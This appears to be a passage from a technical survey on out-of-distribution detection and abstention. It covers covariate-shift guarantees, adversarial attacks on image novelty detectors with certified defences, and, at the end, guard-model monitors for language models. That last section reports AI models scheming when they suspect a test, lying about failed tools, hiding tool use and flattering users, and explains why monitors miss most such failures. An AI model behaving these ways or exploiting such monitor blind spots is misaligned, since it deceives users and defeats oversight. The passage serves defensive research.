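Lowering the tolerance for errors raises the limit on false alarms. With a VC dimension of 10, 100,000 inputs of each kind and a $\delta$ of 5%, a tolerance of 5.9% also limits false alarms to 5.9%. Lowering the tolerance to 2% raises the limit on false alarms to almost 18%.

The same proof covers an adversary who knows the training data, the classifier, the correct rule and the algorithm's code. The adversary sees 100,000 familiar test inputs and replaces as many as they like with anything. The system then chooses which inputs to abstain on. If the adversary replaces 30,000, the system makes at most about 5,900 errors on the whole batch and abstains on at most about 5,900 of the 70,000 untouched inputs. It may abstain on all 30,000 replacements.

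### How much data it takes

For future inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the false-alarm rate is at most $\epsilon^*$ and the error rate on the test distribution at most $2\epsilon^*$, where

$$\epsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{8d\ln 2n}{n}}+\frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}.$$

The table gives the limits for a VC dimension of 10 and a $\delta$ of 5%. The limits in the last column apply separately to errors and false alarms on the batch itself.

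| Training and test inputs, each | Errors on future test inputs | False alarms on future familiar inputs | Each rate on the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 19.9% | 9.9% | 5.9% |
| 1 million | 6.8% | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| 10 million | 2.3% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

The error rate is the share of all test inputs that the system answers wrongly, so the selective risk, the share of its answers that are wrong, can be much higher. If a severe shift makes the system abstain on 95% of test inputs, an error rate of 2.3% means nearly half of its answers could be wrong.

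A hundred times as much data reduces the limits only by a factor of about nine. Without a shift, error bounds shrink faster, roughly in proportion to $d/n$ instead of $\sqrt{d/n}$. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the slower $\sqrt{d/n}$ rate is unavoidable for some classes, apart from logarithmic factors.

Their example has 100,000 training inputs and a VC dimension of 10. Familiar inputs are the numbers from 1 to 800,000, all equally likely. Test inputs come only from the first 2,828 numbers, ten of which have a positive label. The training data include only about 12% of these 2,828 numbers. If the learner abstains on the rest, its false-alarm rate is about 0.3%. If it labels them all negative, its error rate on the test distribution is also about 0.3%. More unlabelled test inputs would not help, because the learner lacks the labels.

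With this amount of data, the guarantee allows errors and false alarms to total 30%, about a hundred times the total that the example shows is unavoidable. The lower bound therefore shows how quickly the limits can shrink with more data, but it doesn't show that the percentages in the table are close to the best possible.

### The repeated-error attack

A selector that ignores the test batch has no defence against repetition. An attacker who finds one input that the system accepts and gets wrong can send it 10,000 times, and every answer will be wrong, however rare such inputs are under the reference distribution.

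Against Rejectron, the attacker can repeat the error only until the copies make up a share $\epsilon$ of the batch. Beyond that, the correct rule becomes a rival that disagrees with $h$ too often, and Rejectron has to abstain on some of the copies. Because this limits only the share of errors, a tolerance of 5.9% still allows up to 5,900 wrong answers in a batch of 100,000, which is little protection if a single one would be a disaster.

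Goldwasser and colleagues tried the attack on images of eight handwritten lower-case letters, with 7,000 training images of each. Half of the 48,000 test images were ordinary letters. For the other half, they took the first image of each letter that the classifier got wrong and made 3,000 near-copies of it, each with one pixel changed by at most 4 on a scale of 256. In a second test, capital letters replaced the near-copies.

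The experiments used a simplified version of the method, which trains a model to distinguish training images from test images and abstains on those that clearly come from the test set. With a suitable threshold, both the false-alarm rate and the error rate among answered images were low in both tests. This version makes only one round of rejections, and the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to it. Thousands of near-copies of eight images are easy to tell apart from ordinary letters, so an attacker who used many different errors would be a harder test.

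They compared it with SelectiveNet, a network that learns from training data alone when to abstain. On the test set with capitals, SelectiveNet refused mainly the capitals and got only 0.8% of the answered images wrong. On the test set with near-copies, it failed on all the crafted images, with a reported error rate of 77%. That rate is too high for this mix of images, because SelectiveNet answered 76% of them and crafted images could make up at most 66% of those answers. The theory does predict failure on the crafted images for any selector that doesn't use the batch.

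### What the guarantee assumes

The correct label for each input must stay the same, so the guarantee covers covariate shift but not concept drift. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of illegal images, where the law could change between training and use.

The correct rule must also belong to the class that the algorithm searches, and the training labels must be right. Even a few wrong labels can lead to many errors or false alarms. Suppose ten rare patterns each make up 1% of familiar scans. All ten are labeled benign in the training data, but one is really cancer, so 1% of the labels are wrong. Nothing in the data shows which pattern is mislabeled. Now suppose the test batch contains only these ten patterns, in equal numbers. If the system calls them all benign, it gets 10% of the test scans wrong. If it abstains on all of them, it has a false-alarm rate of 10%.

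If the best rule in the class is wrong on up to a share $\eta$ of inputs under both distributions, no algorithm can guarantee that errors and false alarms add up to less than $\sqrt{\eta/8}$. When $\eta$ is 1%, this limit is 3.5%, but Rejectron's guarantee allows about 30% errors and 57% false alarms, even with unlimited data. The guarantee also requires the user to know $\eta$ in advance.

Random label errors are less harmful, because more data can cancel them out. But the number of extra labelled inputs the proof needs grows at least in proportion to $dn^2$. With a VC dimension $d$ of 10 and $n$ = 100,000 inputs, that is on the order of 100 billion.

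The third requirement is a large batch of test inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a small batch limits the guarantee just as a small training set does. A hospital that reads routine scans overnight could collect a large batch, but a car has to react to each image immediately. An online platform could answer right away and run the check each evening, but it would then discover an attack only after some damage had been done. A system can also use the selector from one batch on later inputs, but the guarantee lasts only until the test distribution changes again.

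Rejectron also needs an optimiser that can find the rule with the fewest errors on any labelled dataset. To find a rival, it runs this optimiser on a dataset that contains each training input $n+1$ times with the label from $h$, and each test input that the system still answers once with the opposite label. The best rule for this dataset agrees with $h$ on all the training data and disagrees with it on as many of those test inputs as possible.

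Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, point out that exact optimisation of this kind is computationally intractable in the worst case, even for many simple classes. Neural networks can replace the exact optimiser, but the guarantee is then lost because training can miss the worst-case rival. Deep networks also make the bound uninformative. With a VC dimension of one million, limiting false alarms to 1% would take more than two trillion labelled inputs. A network flexible enough to fit the training data and contradict $h$ on the whole batch would make the system abstain on every input, even if the test inputs came from the training distribution.

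A variant called URejectron depends less on a particular classifier. It searches for pairs of rules that agree on the training inputs but disagree on many test inputs, so it needs no labels and also works with more than two classes. However, it requires an even stronger optimiser, and it can abstain on inputs where the labels would have determined the answer.

### Putting a price on abstention

Kalai and Kanade replace the two rates with a single loss, as Chow's rule does. Each error on the test inputs adds 1 to the loss, and each abstention adds $\alpha$. Their algorithm fits a classifier $h$, then chooses where to abstain to minimize the worst-case loss on the test batch, given that the true labels could come from any classifier that agrees with the training labels.

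In the earlier example of patients with no sick cases in the training data, suppose $\alpha$ is 0.05 and 100 test patients fall into 100 different gaps. The sick range can lie in only one gap, so the loss is at most 1 if the system answers everyone and 5 if it abstains on everyone, and it therefore answers. If another 40 patients are together in one gap, the loss on them could be 40 if the system answers and is 2 if it abstains, so it abstains on those 40.

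The average cost per test input then has an expected value of at most

$$\alpha\,TV(P,Q)+\frac{2d\log_2(3n)}{n}.$$

With a VC dimension of 10, 100,000 inputs of each kind, an $\alpha$ of 0.05 and a total variation distance of 0.3, this is about 1.9% (1.5% plus 0.36%). Under the same conditions, Rejectron's guarantee for future inputs implies a cost of at most 22%.

The proof compares the algorithm with someone who knows which test inputs come from the shift. That person could abstain on exactly those inputs, at a cost of $\alpha$ each, and face only the usual uncertainty about the rest. The algorithm lacks this knowledge, but it minimises a worst-case cost that contains no unknown quantities, so its minimum can't be higher than the cost of that person's choice. The same argument works against an adversary who sees the classifier. If the adversary replaces 30% of the batch, the cost is again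 at most about 1.9%, with 95% probability.

This result is consistent with the lower bound for PQ learning. In the example with 2,828 numbers, a PQ learner is penalized for abstaining on numbers that would also occur under the reference distribution. When each abstention carries a penalty instead, only the actual test inputs count, and the learner can abstain on nearly all of them. The total variation distance is 0.996, so the bound already includes almost the full penalty for abstaining on every test input. Kalai and Kanade show that their method also gives PQ guarantees of the same order as Rejectron's, at least on average, while the reverse conversion gives weaker results.

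Total variation distance can exaggerate the need to abstain. If familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and test inputs between 0 and 0.5, the distance is 0.5. But each test input is only twice as common as before, so the error rate of a system that always answers can at most double. A refined bound that accounts for this is about 0.7% with the earlier numbers, compared with 2.9% for the simpler bound.

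For classification, the method still needs the powerful optimiser. For linear regression, Kalai and Kanade give a polynomial-time algorithm that doesn't need one, although the part of the bound that doesn't depend on the shift shrinks more slowly, at about $1/\sqrt n$.

### Efficient algorithms for simpler data

Without assumptions about the training data, PQ learning seems to be too slow even for halfspaces, which label inputs by which side of a flat boundary they fall on. Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan (2024) report in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* that researchers believe this task takes time exponential in the square root of the number of input features. The paper gives faster algorithms for the case where the training inputs follow a standard distribution, such as a Gaussian, and the test inputs remain arbitrary.

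The simplest case needs no test batch. Suppose inputs have two features, follow a standard Gaussian distribution in training, and get their labels from a line through the centre. With enough training data, the learner can estimate the line's direction to within one degree. It abstains on inputs within one degree of the estimated line, on either side. These wedges cover 4 of 360 degrees, so the false-alarm rate is about 1.1%. The learner's answers on all other inputs are correct, whatever their source, and repeating an input doesn't help an attacker.

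This fails if the line can be far from the centre. Nearly all training inputs may then lie on one side of it and have the same label, so the data contain almost no information about the line's direction. The test inputs could all lie far out, near the true boundary.

Goel and colleagues handle this case by removing outliers from the test distribution. Their method looks for a low-degree polynomial in the input features whose average squared value is much higher on the test inputs than on familiar ones. If it finds one, there must be a threshold for the squared value above which test inputs are far more common than familiar ones, and the method abstains on inputs above that threshold. It repeats this until no such polynomial remains.

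The procedure works because low-degree polynomials can closely approximate these rules from above and below. If none of these polynomials takes unusually large values on the remaining test inputs, a polynomial that fits the training labels well is also accurate on those inputs. Besides halfspaces, the procedure works for combinations of several halfspaces and, when the inputs are made of random bits, for decision trees.

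For halfspaces with correct labels, the running time with $D$ features is $D^{O(\log(1/\epsilon))}$, a large theoretical improvement, but the algorithm is still slow in practice when $\epsilon$ is small. If labels can be wrong, the exponent grows roughly as $1/\epsilon^4$, which is 10,000 for an $\epsilon$ of 10%. The faster algorithms also avoid the computational obstacle by assuming a Gaussian reference distribution, which real images don't follow, though a maker can at least examine that assumption before deployment.

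### Refusing the whole batch

A learner can also test the batch for a shift and reject the whole batch if it fails the test. In this framework, called testable learning with distribution shift, the learner must accept a batch from the reference distribution, and its classifier must be accurate on any batch it accepts. This suits deciding whether to use a system at a new hospital, where a refusal covering the whole site is useful.

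Early algorithms compared the averages of low-degree polynomials on the training and test inputs. Goel and colleagues point out that these tests can reject a batch after a tiny shift. Suppose a feature follows a standard normal distribution, so its fourth power averages 3. A single faulty reading of 20 in a batch of 10,000 raises that average by 16. The learner would then refuse the whole batch, although getting that one input wrong would add only 0.01 percentage points to the error rate.

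Their outlier removal gives the first learners of this kind that tolerate small shifts. These learners accept a batch when the total variation distance between the training and test distributions is at most a constant multiple of the target error rate. Refusing the whole batch can also take less computation than choosing which inputs to refuse. For halfspaces with imperfect labels, the exponent in the running time grows roughly as $1/\epsilon^2$ instead of $1/\epsilon^4$. However, an attacker who controls a modest share of the input stream can make a system that refuses whole batches reject everyone's inputs.

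### Answering one input at a time

Online learning with abstention handles inputs one by one, in any order, without a batch or a reference distribution. The system receives the correct answer after each input, for instance from the person it defers to. The aim is to limit the total number of errors and abstentions.

If the correct rule is one of 1,000 candidates, the system can avoid all errors by answering only when every candidate not yet ruled out agrees. Each time it abstains, the correct answer rules out at least one candidate, so it abstains at most 999 times. If it instead follows the majority of the remaining candidates, it never abstains and makes at most nine errors, because each error rules out at least half of them.

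One compromise is for the system to follow the majority when fewer than 32 candidates disagree with it, and otherwise abstain. Each abstention then eliminates at least 32 candidates, so the system abstains at most 31 times before its first error. An error leaves at most 31 candidates, and from then on the system answers only when they all agree. In total, it makes at most one error and abstains at most about 60 times. Goldwasser and colleagues cite 2010 work by Amin Sayedi, Morteza Zadimoghaddam and Avrim Blum on this trade-off between errors and abstentions.

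These limits depend on having a finite list of candidates. Goldwasser and colleagues note that even intervals on a line are impossible to learn in this setting. Suppose patients are sick when a measurement is above some unknown cut-off. An adversary can always choose the next measurement between the highest known healthy value and the lowest known sick one. Both labels are possible there, so any answer may be wrong, and abstaining only narrows the gap. The adversary can continue forever, so the total number of errors and abstentions has no limit.

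## Detectors against deliberately crafted inputs

A low average miss rate offers little protection against an attacker who chooses the inputs, because the attacker needs to find only one input that the detector misses and can then reuse it. If a detector misses 0.1% of the images from some source, an attacker who submits random images from that source has an even chance of getting one through within about 700 attempts. An attacker with a copy of the detector can make all these attempts in private. Rejectron limits this reuse, but most detectors judge each input separately.

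### Attacker models

Most research assumes that the attacker starts from an existing image and can change it only slightly. A common limit is 8/255, where each colour value can change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, and a person still sees the same image. Other work limits the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images, which allows a large change to a few pixels or a tiny change to all of them.

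An attacker who isn't limited to small changes can send only inputs that the detector accepts, so no detector has a useful worst-case miss rate. *Out-of-Distribution Data* (Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2024) gives financial fraud and malware as areas where systems receive both novel and crafted inputs. Criminals in these areas have no reason to keep their changes invisible, so results about small changes can describe a weaker attacker than the one a system faces.

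The attacker's knowledge also matters. An attacker who knows the detector can tailor an input to it. Without that knowledge, an attacker can craft an input against a different detector and hope it fools both. Tampering with the training data to plant a hidden trigger is a separate problem.

Karunanayake and colleagues distinguish attacks on the detector from attacks on the classifier behind it. An attack on the detector can have either of two targets. The attacker can make a novel input look familiar, so that the system answers it, or make a familiar input look novel, so that the system abstains and a person has to step in. Let $s$ be a novelty score, $t$ the threshold above which the detector flags an input, and $r$ the largest change allowed. For a random novel input $Z$ and a random familiar input $X$, the worst-case miss rate and false-alarm rate are

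$$m_r = P\Big(\min_{\|\delta\|\le r} s(Z+\delta) \le t\Big), \qquad a_r = P\Big(\max_{\|\delta\|\le r} s(X+\delta) > t\Big).$$

In the error budget, $m_r$ can replace the ordinary miss rate if the attacker starts from a random novel input.

### Image detectors under attack

Small changes to images can push a detector's AUROC below the 50% that guessing would give. Suppose novelty scores follow normal distributions with standard deviation 1, centred at 0 for familiar images and 3 for novel ones, which gives an AUROC of 98%. An attacker who can move any score by 2 can reduce the AUROC to 76% by lowering the scores of novel images. Also raising the scores of familiar images reduces it to 24%, because a novel image then usually scores lower than a familiar one.

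Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, measured this effect with CIFAR-10 as the familiar images and eight other datasets as the novel ones. The attacker knew the detector and could change each image by up to 8/255. The table gives the average AUROC for some of the detectors.

| Detector | No attack | Familiar images altered | Novel images altered | Both altered |
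|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis distance | 99.5% | 13.6% | 49.5% | 0.0% |
| Vision transformer, softmax | 97.5% | 44.8% | 17.2% | 0.2% |
| ALOE, softmax | 84.3% | 66.4% | 53.8% | 28.7% |
| HAT, Mahalanobis distance | 78.9% | 57.2% | 58.6% | 36.9% |
| ATD | 94.3% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 69.3% |

A vision transformer, a type of large image network, was the best detector in this comparison without an attack and the worst with one. HAT is a classifier trained on altered familiar images, and ALOE was also trained on altered novel ones. When both familiar and novel images were altered, every detector that existed before the study did worse than guessing. The exception in the table is the researchers' own detector, ATD, which is trained on altered familiar images, altered photographs of food and artificial novel examples. The researchers attacked ATD with ten times as many steps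 as the others, so the comparison doesn't favor it.

Some earlier defences had looked better because their developers had attacked the classifier instead of the detector. OSAD, one of these defences, had an AUROC of 81% when Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked its classifier, but only 54% when they attacked its detector. Secrecy also helped ATD, which had an AUROC of at least 86.5% on images altered to fool seven other detectors, but 69.3% against an attacker who knew how ATD worked. A developer can't rely on that difference for long if attackers can probe the system and build a close copy.

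A detector that resists attacks on novel inputs may not resist attacks on familiar ones, and vice versa. ATOM, which was trained to resist only altered novel images, had an AUROC of 98.3% without an attack and 15.6% when the attacker altered the familiar images. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, found the same asymmetry in two detectors that slightly change each input before scoring it. ODIN changes the input to raise the network's confidence and PRO to lower it, and each resists attacks in only one direction. Their detector, ROSS, scores many noisy copies of the input, takes the median, and gives a bonus to familiar-looking inputs whose scores vary little. It beat earlier methods by up to 40 percentage points of AUROC under attack. Stoica et al. attribute part of this resistance to ROSS not using gradients,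 which describe how a score responds to small changes in the input. This is weaker evidence of resistance than it seems, because an attacker can also try many noisy copies to estimate how the median responds.

Other recent detectors have also improved, although their tests differ too much for a ranking:

- Mirzaei and Mathis (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, raised detection under attack from 37.8% to 80.1% with CIFAR-10 as the familiar images and CIFAR-100 as the novel ones, and from 29.0% to 67.0% with the two swapped. Their network pulls the features of a slightly altered image back towards a stable point. Training encourages this behaviour but doesn't prove it for any given image.
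- *RODEO* (2025) tests detectors whose familiar images all show one CIFAR-10 class. Its average AUROC was 87.4% without an attack, 85.6% when the attacker didn't know the detector, and about 70% under two stronger attacks.
- *HALO* (2025) reports AUROCs of 34% and 43% in two tests with CIFAR-100 as the familiar images and both sides altered.
- *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) covers inspection systems that have only a few examples of a normal product. An attack reduced their AUROC from above 75% to between 21% and 34%. With a defence and four normal examples, it was 76%, 62% and 59% on three datasets.

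Even 80.1% is a poor result for a safety system. If scores for both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, a threshold that flags 5% of the altered familiar images would miss about two thirds of the altered novel ones.

Detectors also struggle against attacks that were not designed to evade them. *TriScore* (2026) tests detectors on images that ten attacks had altered to fool a classifier. Its method had the best AUROC in 27 of 40 combinations of attack and network, and its average AUROC was at least 62% on each of the four networks. On RegNet, its average was 72%, about one point above the next best detector. Under the same assumption about scores, a detector with an AUROC of 72% would miss nearly 80% of these images when it flags 5% of ordinary ones.

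### Capping confidence with interval bounds

A detector that withstands one attack may still fail against a better one, unless a certificate proves a limit that holds for every allowed change to the input. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, certified that a classifier's confidence stays low throughout a region around a novel image, so no small change within that region can make the image look familiar to the classifier.

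They use interval bound propagation, which tracks the range of values each neuron can take. Suppose two pixel values can vary from 0.4 to 0.6 and from 0.1 to 0.3, and a neuron computes twice the first minus the second. Its output must lie between $2\times0.4-0.3=0.5$ and $2\times0.6-0.1=1.1$. Repeating this for every neuron in every layer gives an upper limit $u_{kl}$ on how far the logit of class $k$ can exceed that of class $l$. The confidence for any allowed change is then at most

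$$\max_k \frac{1}{\sum_l e^{-u_{kl}}}, \qquad u_{kk}=0 .$$

If no logit of a ten-class classifier can exceed another by more than 1, the classifier's confidence can't go above $1/(1+9e^{-1})$, or about 23%. In one example, a CIFAR-10 classifier provably gives at most 22.7% confidence to any image within 0.01 of a photograph of a chimpanzee, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

The bounds can be much too loose. If two neurons always have the same value, somewhere between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but their intervals show only that it lies between −1 and 1. These errors grow from layer to layer, and an ordinary network gets a guaranteed AUROC of 0%. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore trained networks to keep the upper limit on confidence low for a set of 50 million small photographs. The table shows AUROCs on test images from other collections for the version that applied this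 training to every novel image.

| Familiar images | Novel images | Radius | No attack | Under attack | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Greyscale CIFAR-10 | 0.3 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| Handwritten digits | Handwritten letters | 0.3 | 99.0% | 53.8% | 3.3% |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 99.7% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 70.0% | 54.7% | 54.2% |

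The true worst case lies between the last two columns. The guarantee is nearly as good as the detector's ordinary performance for house numbers but almost worthless for letters, although the network separates unaltered letters from digits very well. The worst-case training lowered ordinary detection on CIFAR-10 because some of the 50 million photographs showed CIFAR-10 classes. Applying it only to the easiest 80% of the photographs raised the AUROC without an attack to 85.6% but reduced the guaranteed AUROC to 42.3%.

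Certificates extend the earlier 300-image test to altered images. If 300 independent images from a novel source all have certified confidences below the detector's threshold, then, with 95% confidence, at most about 1% of images from that source can get past the detector after a change within the radius. This is a bound on $m_r$, and better attacks can't weaken it. It doesn't cover larger changes, other sources or an attacker who searches for the remaining 1%. It also doesn't cover familiar images, which an attacker could still alter to trigger abstention.

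### Certificates from added noise

Interval bounds become unusable for large networks, but randomised smoothing works with any classifier because it needs only the classifier's outputs on noisy copies of the input. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved the first tight guarantee for the predicted label. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) adapted the idea to bound confidence.

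Their smoothed classifier averages the original classifier's probabilities over copies of the input with random Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. Two images that are close together have similar sets of noisy copies, so the average can't change quickly. It rises by at most $\sqrt{2/\pi}/\sigma$ per unit of Euclidean distance. If the smoothed confidence is $p$, and $p$ is above 50%, then

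$$\text{confidence} \le p+\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\Phi^{-1}(p) \quad\text{within a distance of } \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

With their $\sigma$ of 0.12 and a confidence of 60%, the radius is 0.03 and the upper limit is 80%. A change of size 0.03, spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, moves each value by about a seventh of one step on the 255-step scale. Above a confidence of about 66%, the limit exceeds 100% and is uninformative.

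Franco and colleagues report a guaranteed AUROC of 89.0% on CIFAR-10 for DISTRO, which combines a denoiser with an existing certified detector, but this figure isn't a lower limit on the AUROC under attack. They give a score of zero, the most novel possible, to every image with a smoothed confidence of 50% or less, although they have no certificate for that score. They also use the upper limit on confidence for familiar images, which makes those images easier to separate from novel ones. Their proof would allow a sounder calculation, since the smoothed confidence changes slowly at any level. Within a fixed distance $r$, a smoothed confidence of $p$ can rise to at most $p+\sqrt{2/\pi}\,r/\sigma$, even when $p$ is below 50%.

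DISTRO also has a certificate from interval bounds for novel images perturbed within a radius of 0.01. Its AUROC, averaged over several collections of novel images, was 98.7% without an attack and 83.2% under attack, with a guaranteed minimum of 59.5%. It classified 95.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly. The smoothing certificate requires 10,000 noisy copies of each image, has a small chance of being wrong, and applies only to the smoothed classifier.

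### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

An attacker can also alter a familiar image so that the classifier mislabels it. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proves that a system that detects changes up to a distance $r$ can be turned into one that labels images correctly despite changes up to $r/2$.

Call a system robust at an image $x$ if it labels $x$ correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every input within $r$ of $x$. The new classifier receives an altered image $\hat x$ and works as follows:

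1. If the original system gives $\hat x$ a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects $\hat x$, search for any input within $r/2$ of $\hat x$ that it does label, and return the label of that input.

Suppose $\hat x$ is within $r/2$ of $x$. The search succeeds because $x$ itself is in range and the original system labels it. Any input the search finds is within $r/2$ of $\hat x$, and so within $r/2+r/2=r$ of $x$. The original system labels this input, and by assumption any label it gives within $r$ of $x$ is correct. The new classifier is therefore correct at $\hat x$ whenever the original system is robust at $x$.

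Error-correcting codes work the same way. If the only valid messages are 000 and 111, a receiver can detect up to two flipped digits, or correct one by choosing the nearest valid message.

The classifier is impractical because there are about $10^{2931}$ candidates to search for a CIFAR-10 image with changes of up to four steps per colour value. But building it requires no additional training data, and Tramèr argues that current robust classifiers are limited more by data than by computing power. A claim about detection at distance $r$ should therefore be about as surprising as the same claim about classification at $r/2$.

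Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors, and 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any known. Raghuram and colleagues' detector for CIFAR-10 had a 5% error rate on ordinary images, missed at most 19% of attacks and raised false alarms on at most 20% of ordinary images. Even if none of these failures overlap, it handles at least 56% of images correctly at a Euclidean distance of 4. The most robust known classifier was correct on 10% at a distance of 2. Raghuram and colleagues also claimed that their detector worked on handwritten digits for changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit.

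The likely explanation is weak testing, since most of the 14 detectors had faced only fixed attacks that weren't designed to evade them, and later researchers broke many of them with better attacks. Certified results can't have this problem, and they closely match the theorem. A certified detector handled 37% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under perturbations of up to 8/255, while a certified classifier handled 39% correctly under perturbations of up to 4/255.

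The theorem doesn't prove that any particular detector fails. A detector could be a real breakthrough, or unlimited computing power might make robust classification easier than researchers expect. Abstention still has some value, because it doubles the distance over which a system avoids wrong answers. The proof also applies only to distances that obey the triangle inequality, and the usual measure for a sticker or patch on an image does not.

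More importantly for novelty detection, the theorem concerns altered versions of familiar images, which have a correct label to recover. A novel image may have none, so the theorem doesn't imply that detecting an altered novel image is as hard as classification. Results from Bitterwolf and colleagues suggest that it can be easier. Their CIFAR-10 networks had 90.1% accuracy, with certified low confidence within a radius of 0.01 of many novel images. Accuracy was 71.2% for a classifier trained with the same kind of bounds to certify its labels on familiar images, at a slightly smaller radius.

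## Novelty detection and abstention in language models

A large language model has no obvious reference distribution. Users can type anything, so many harmless prompts resemble nothing in a calibration set. The training data cover so much of the public internet that it is hard to name a clearly novel text. The failure can also be in the reply to an ordinary question, as when a model tells the user a flattering lie. A developer therefore has to choose what counts as familiar before a detector can measure departures from it.

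### Adding novelty scores to a guard model

Many developers run a second model, called a guard model, that classifies conversations as safe or unsafe. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested how guard models handle kinds of failure that were missing from their training. Existing guard models have had so much safety training that such failures are hard to find, so the researchers trained their own on about 85,000 labelled conversations that left out seven known kinds of failure. They used these seven kinds as tests in a benchmark called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution).

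Four of the tests have unusual prompts:

- jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training
- conversations in which the model lies about a missing or failed software tool
- conversations in which it hides its use of a tool
- programming questions that it answers with insecure code

In the other three, the prompts are ordinary, but in its replies the model schemes after noticing that it may be in a test, flatters the user to an extreme degree, or tries to control what the user does.

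Feng and colleagues added two novelty scores to the guard model's own score. The first is the Mahalanobis distance between the guard model's internal representation of a conversation and those of safe training conversations. The second is perplexity, which is high when a language model trained on the safe conversations predicts the text badly. They gave the novelty scores as much weight as possible without reducing the share of familiar unsafe conversations that the monitor caught. They set every monitor's threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. The table shows the share of unsafe conversations that each version caught, using a guard model built on Gemma 2 9B.

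| Unsafe conversations | Guard alone | With Mahalanobis | With perplexity | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 61.1% | 70.0% |
| Lies about missing tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 8.5% | 0.1% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 45.7% | 51.4% |
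| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% | 58.6% | 59.9% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 88.1% | 89.7% |
| Average of all eight | 38.8% | 44.8% | 43.1% | 45.7% |

The paper's main result is a rise in the average from 39% to 45%. That average includes the familiar kinds of unsafe conversation, which the guard model already handled well. On the seven unfamiliar kinds alone, the monitor with both detectors caught 39.2%, compared with 31.3% for the guard model. This gain is slightly larger than the gain in the overall average, but the monitor still missed about 61%.

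The results for tools and code are especially poor. Flagging conversations at random would catch 1% of them with the same budget, and the guard model did worse than that on two of these three tests. Perplexity didn't help because it is averaged over the whole conversation, so one false sentence about a failed tool barely changes it. Flattery raises the average more because it runs through an entire reply. Mahalanobis distance helped most when the representations were far from the line along which the safe and unsafe training conversations lay.

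Novelty scores improved detection more than a larger guard model did. In the Qwen2.5 family, the best combination of a 1.5-billion-parameter guard model and a novelty detector matched or beat a 32-billion-parameter guard model alone. More varied training data helped only sometimes. The researchers trained guard models on six of the seven unfamiliar kinds and tested them on the seventh. These models did much better on hidden tool use and scheming than a pool of models that had each trained on one extra kind, but the difference was small for most of the others.

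The 1% false-alarm rate applies only to familiar conversations. When the researchers translated safe conversations into Swahili, the guard model flagged none of them, but the version with Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4%. The version with perplexity alone flagged 10.9%. Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the data used to compute the Mahalanobis distance cut that version's false-alarm rate to 7.6% and did not change average detection on the unsafe tests. This repair is easy once someone has noticed the problem and checked that the new conversations are harmless. However, it might also make harmful Swahili conversations look familiar, and the benchmark contains no such conversations to test this.

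### Modelling safe use alone

A developer can also drop the guard model and treat every departure from safe use as suspicious. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Typical*, built a detector of this kind, called T3, from about 40,000 ordinary instructions and questions, with no harmful examples. It works in three steps:

1. Three text encoders each turn a new prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings are close together.
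2. For each encoder, T3 computes four measures of how the prompt lies among the safe ones. Two are based on how many safe prompts count the new prompt among their near neighbours. The other two are based on how many safe prompts lie near the new one.
3. A simple statistical model, fitted to the twelve resulting numbers for safe prompts, flags prompts whose numbers are unusual.

Ganguly and colleagues set the threshold to catch 95% of harmful prompts and measured how many safe prompts T3 then flagged. The table compares the better of T3's two versions with the best other method on each benchmark. The first three benchmarks contain offensive or hateful text, and the rest mostly contain requests for harmful help.

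| Benchmark | Safe prompts flagged by T3 | Safe prompts flagged by the best other method |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 2.0% | 51.7% (Perspective API) |
| Davidson | 3.5% | 10.7% (Perspective API) |
| Civil Comments | 17.2% | 14.1% (Perspective API) |
| AdvBench | 15.8% | 66.5% (PolyGuard) |
| JailbreakBench | 45.4% | 66.9% (Llama Guard 3) |
| HarmBench | 58.5% | 36.0% (Llama Guard 3) |
| BeaverTails | 78.5% | 72.7% (PolyGuard) |
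| XSTest | 81.4% | 73.8% (Perspective API) |

The paper claims a 37-fold reduction in false alarms on OffensEval, but this is relative to a guard model called DuoGuard. The Perspective API, a commercial service for detecting toxic comments, had fewer false alarms than DuoGuard in the same comparison, so the reduction relative to the best alternative is about 26-fold. On four of the eight benchmarks in the table, another method did better than T3.

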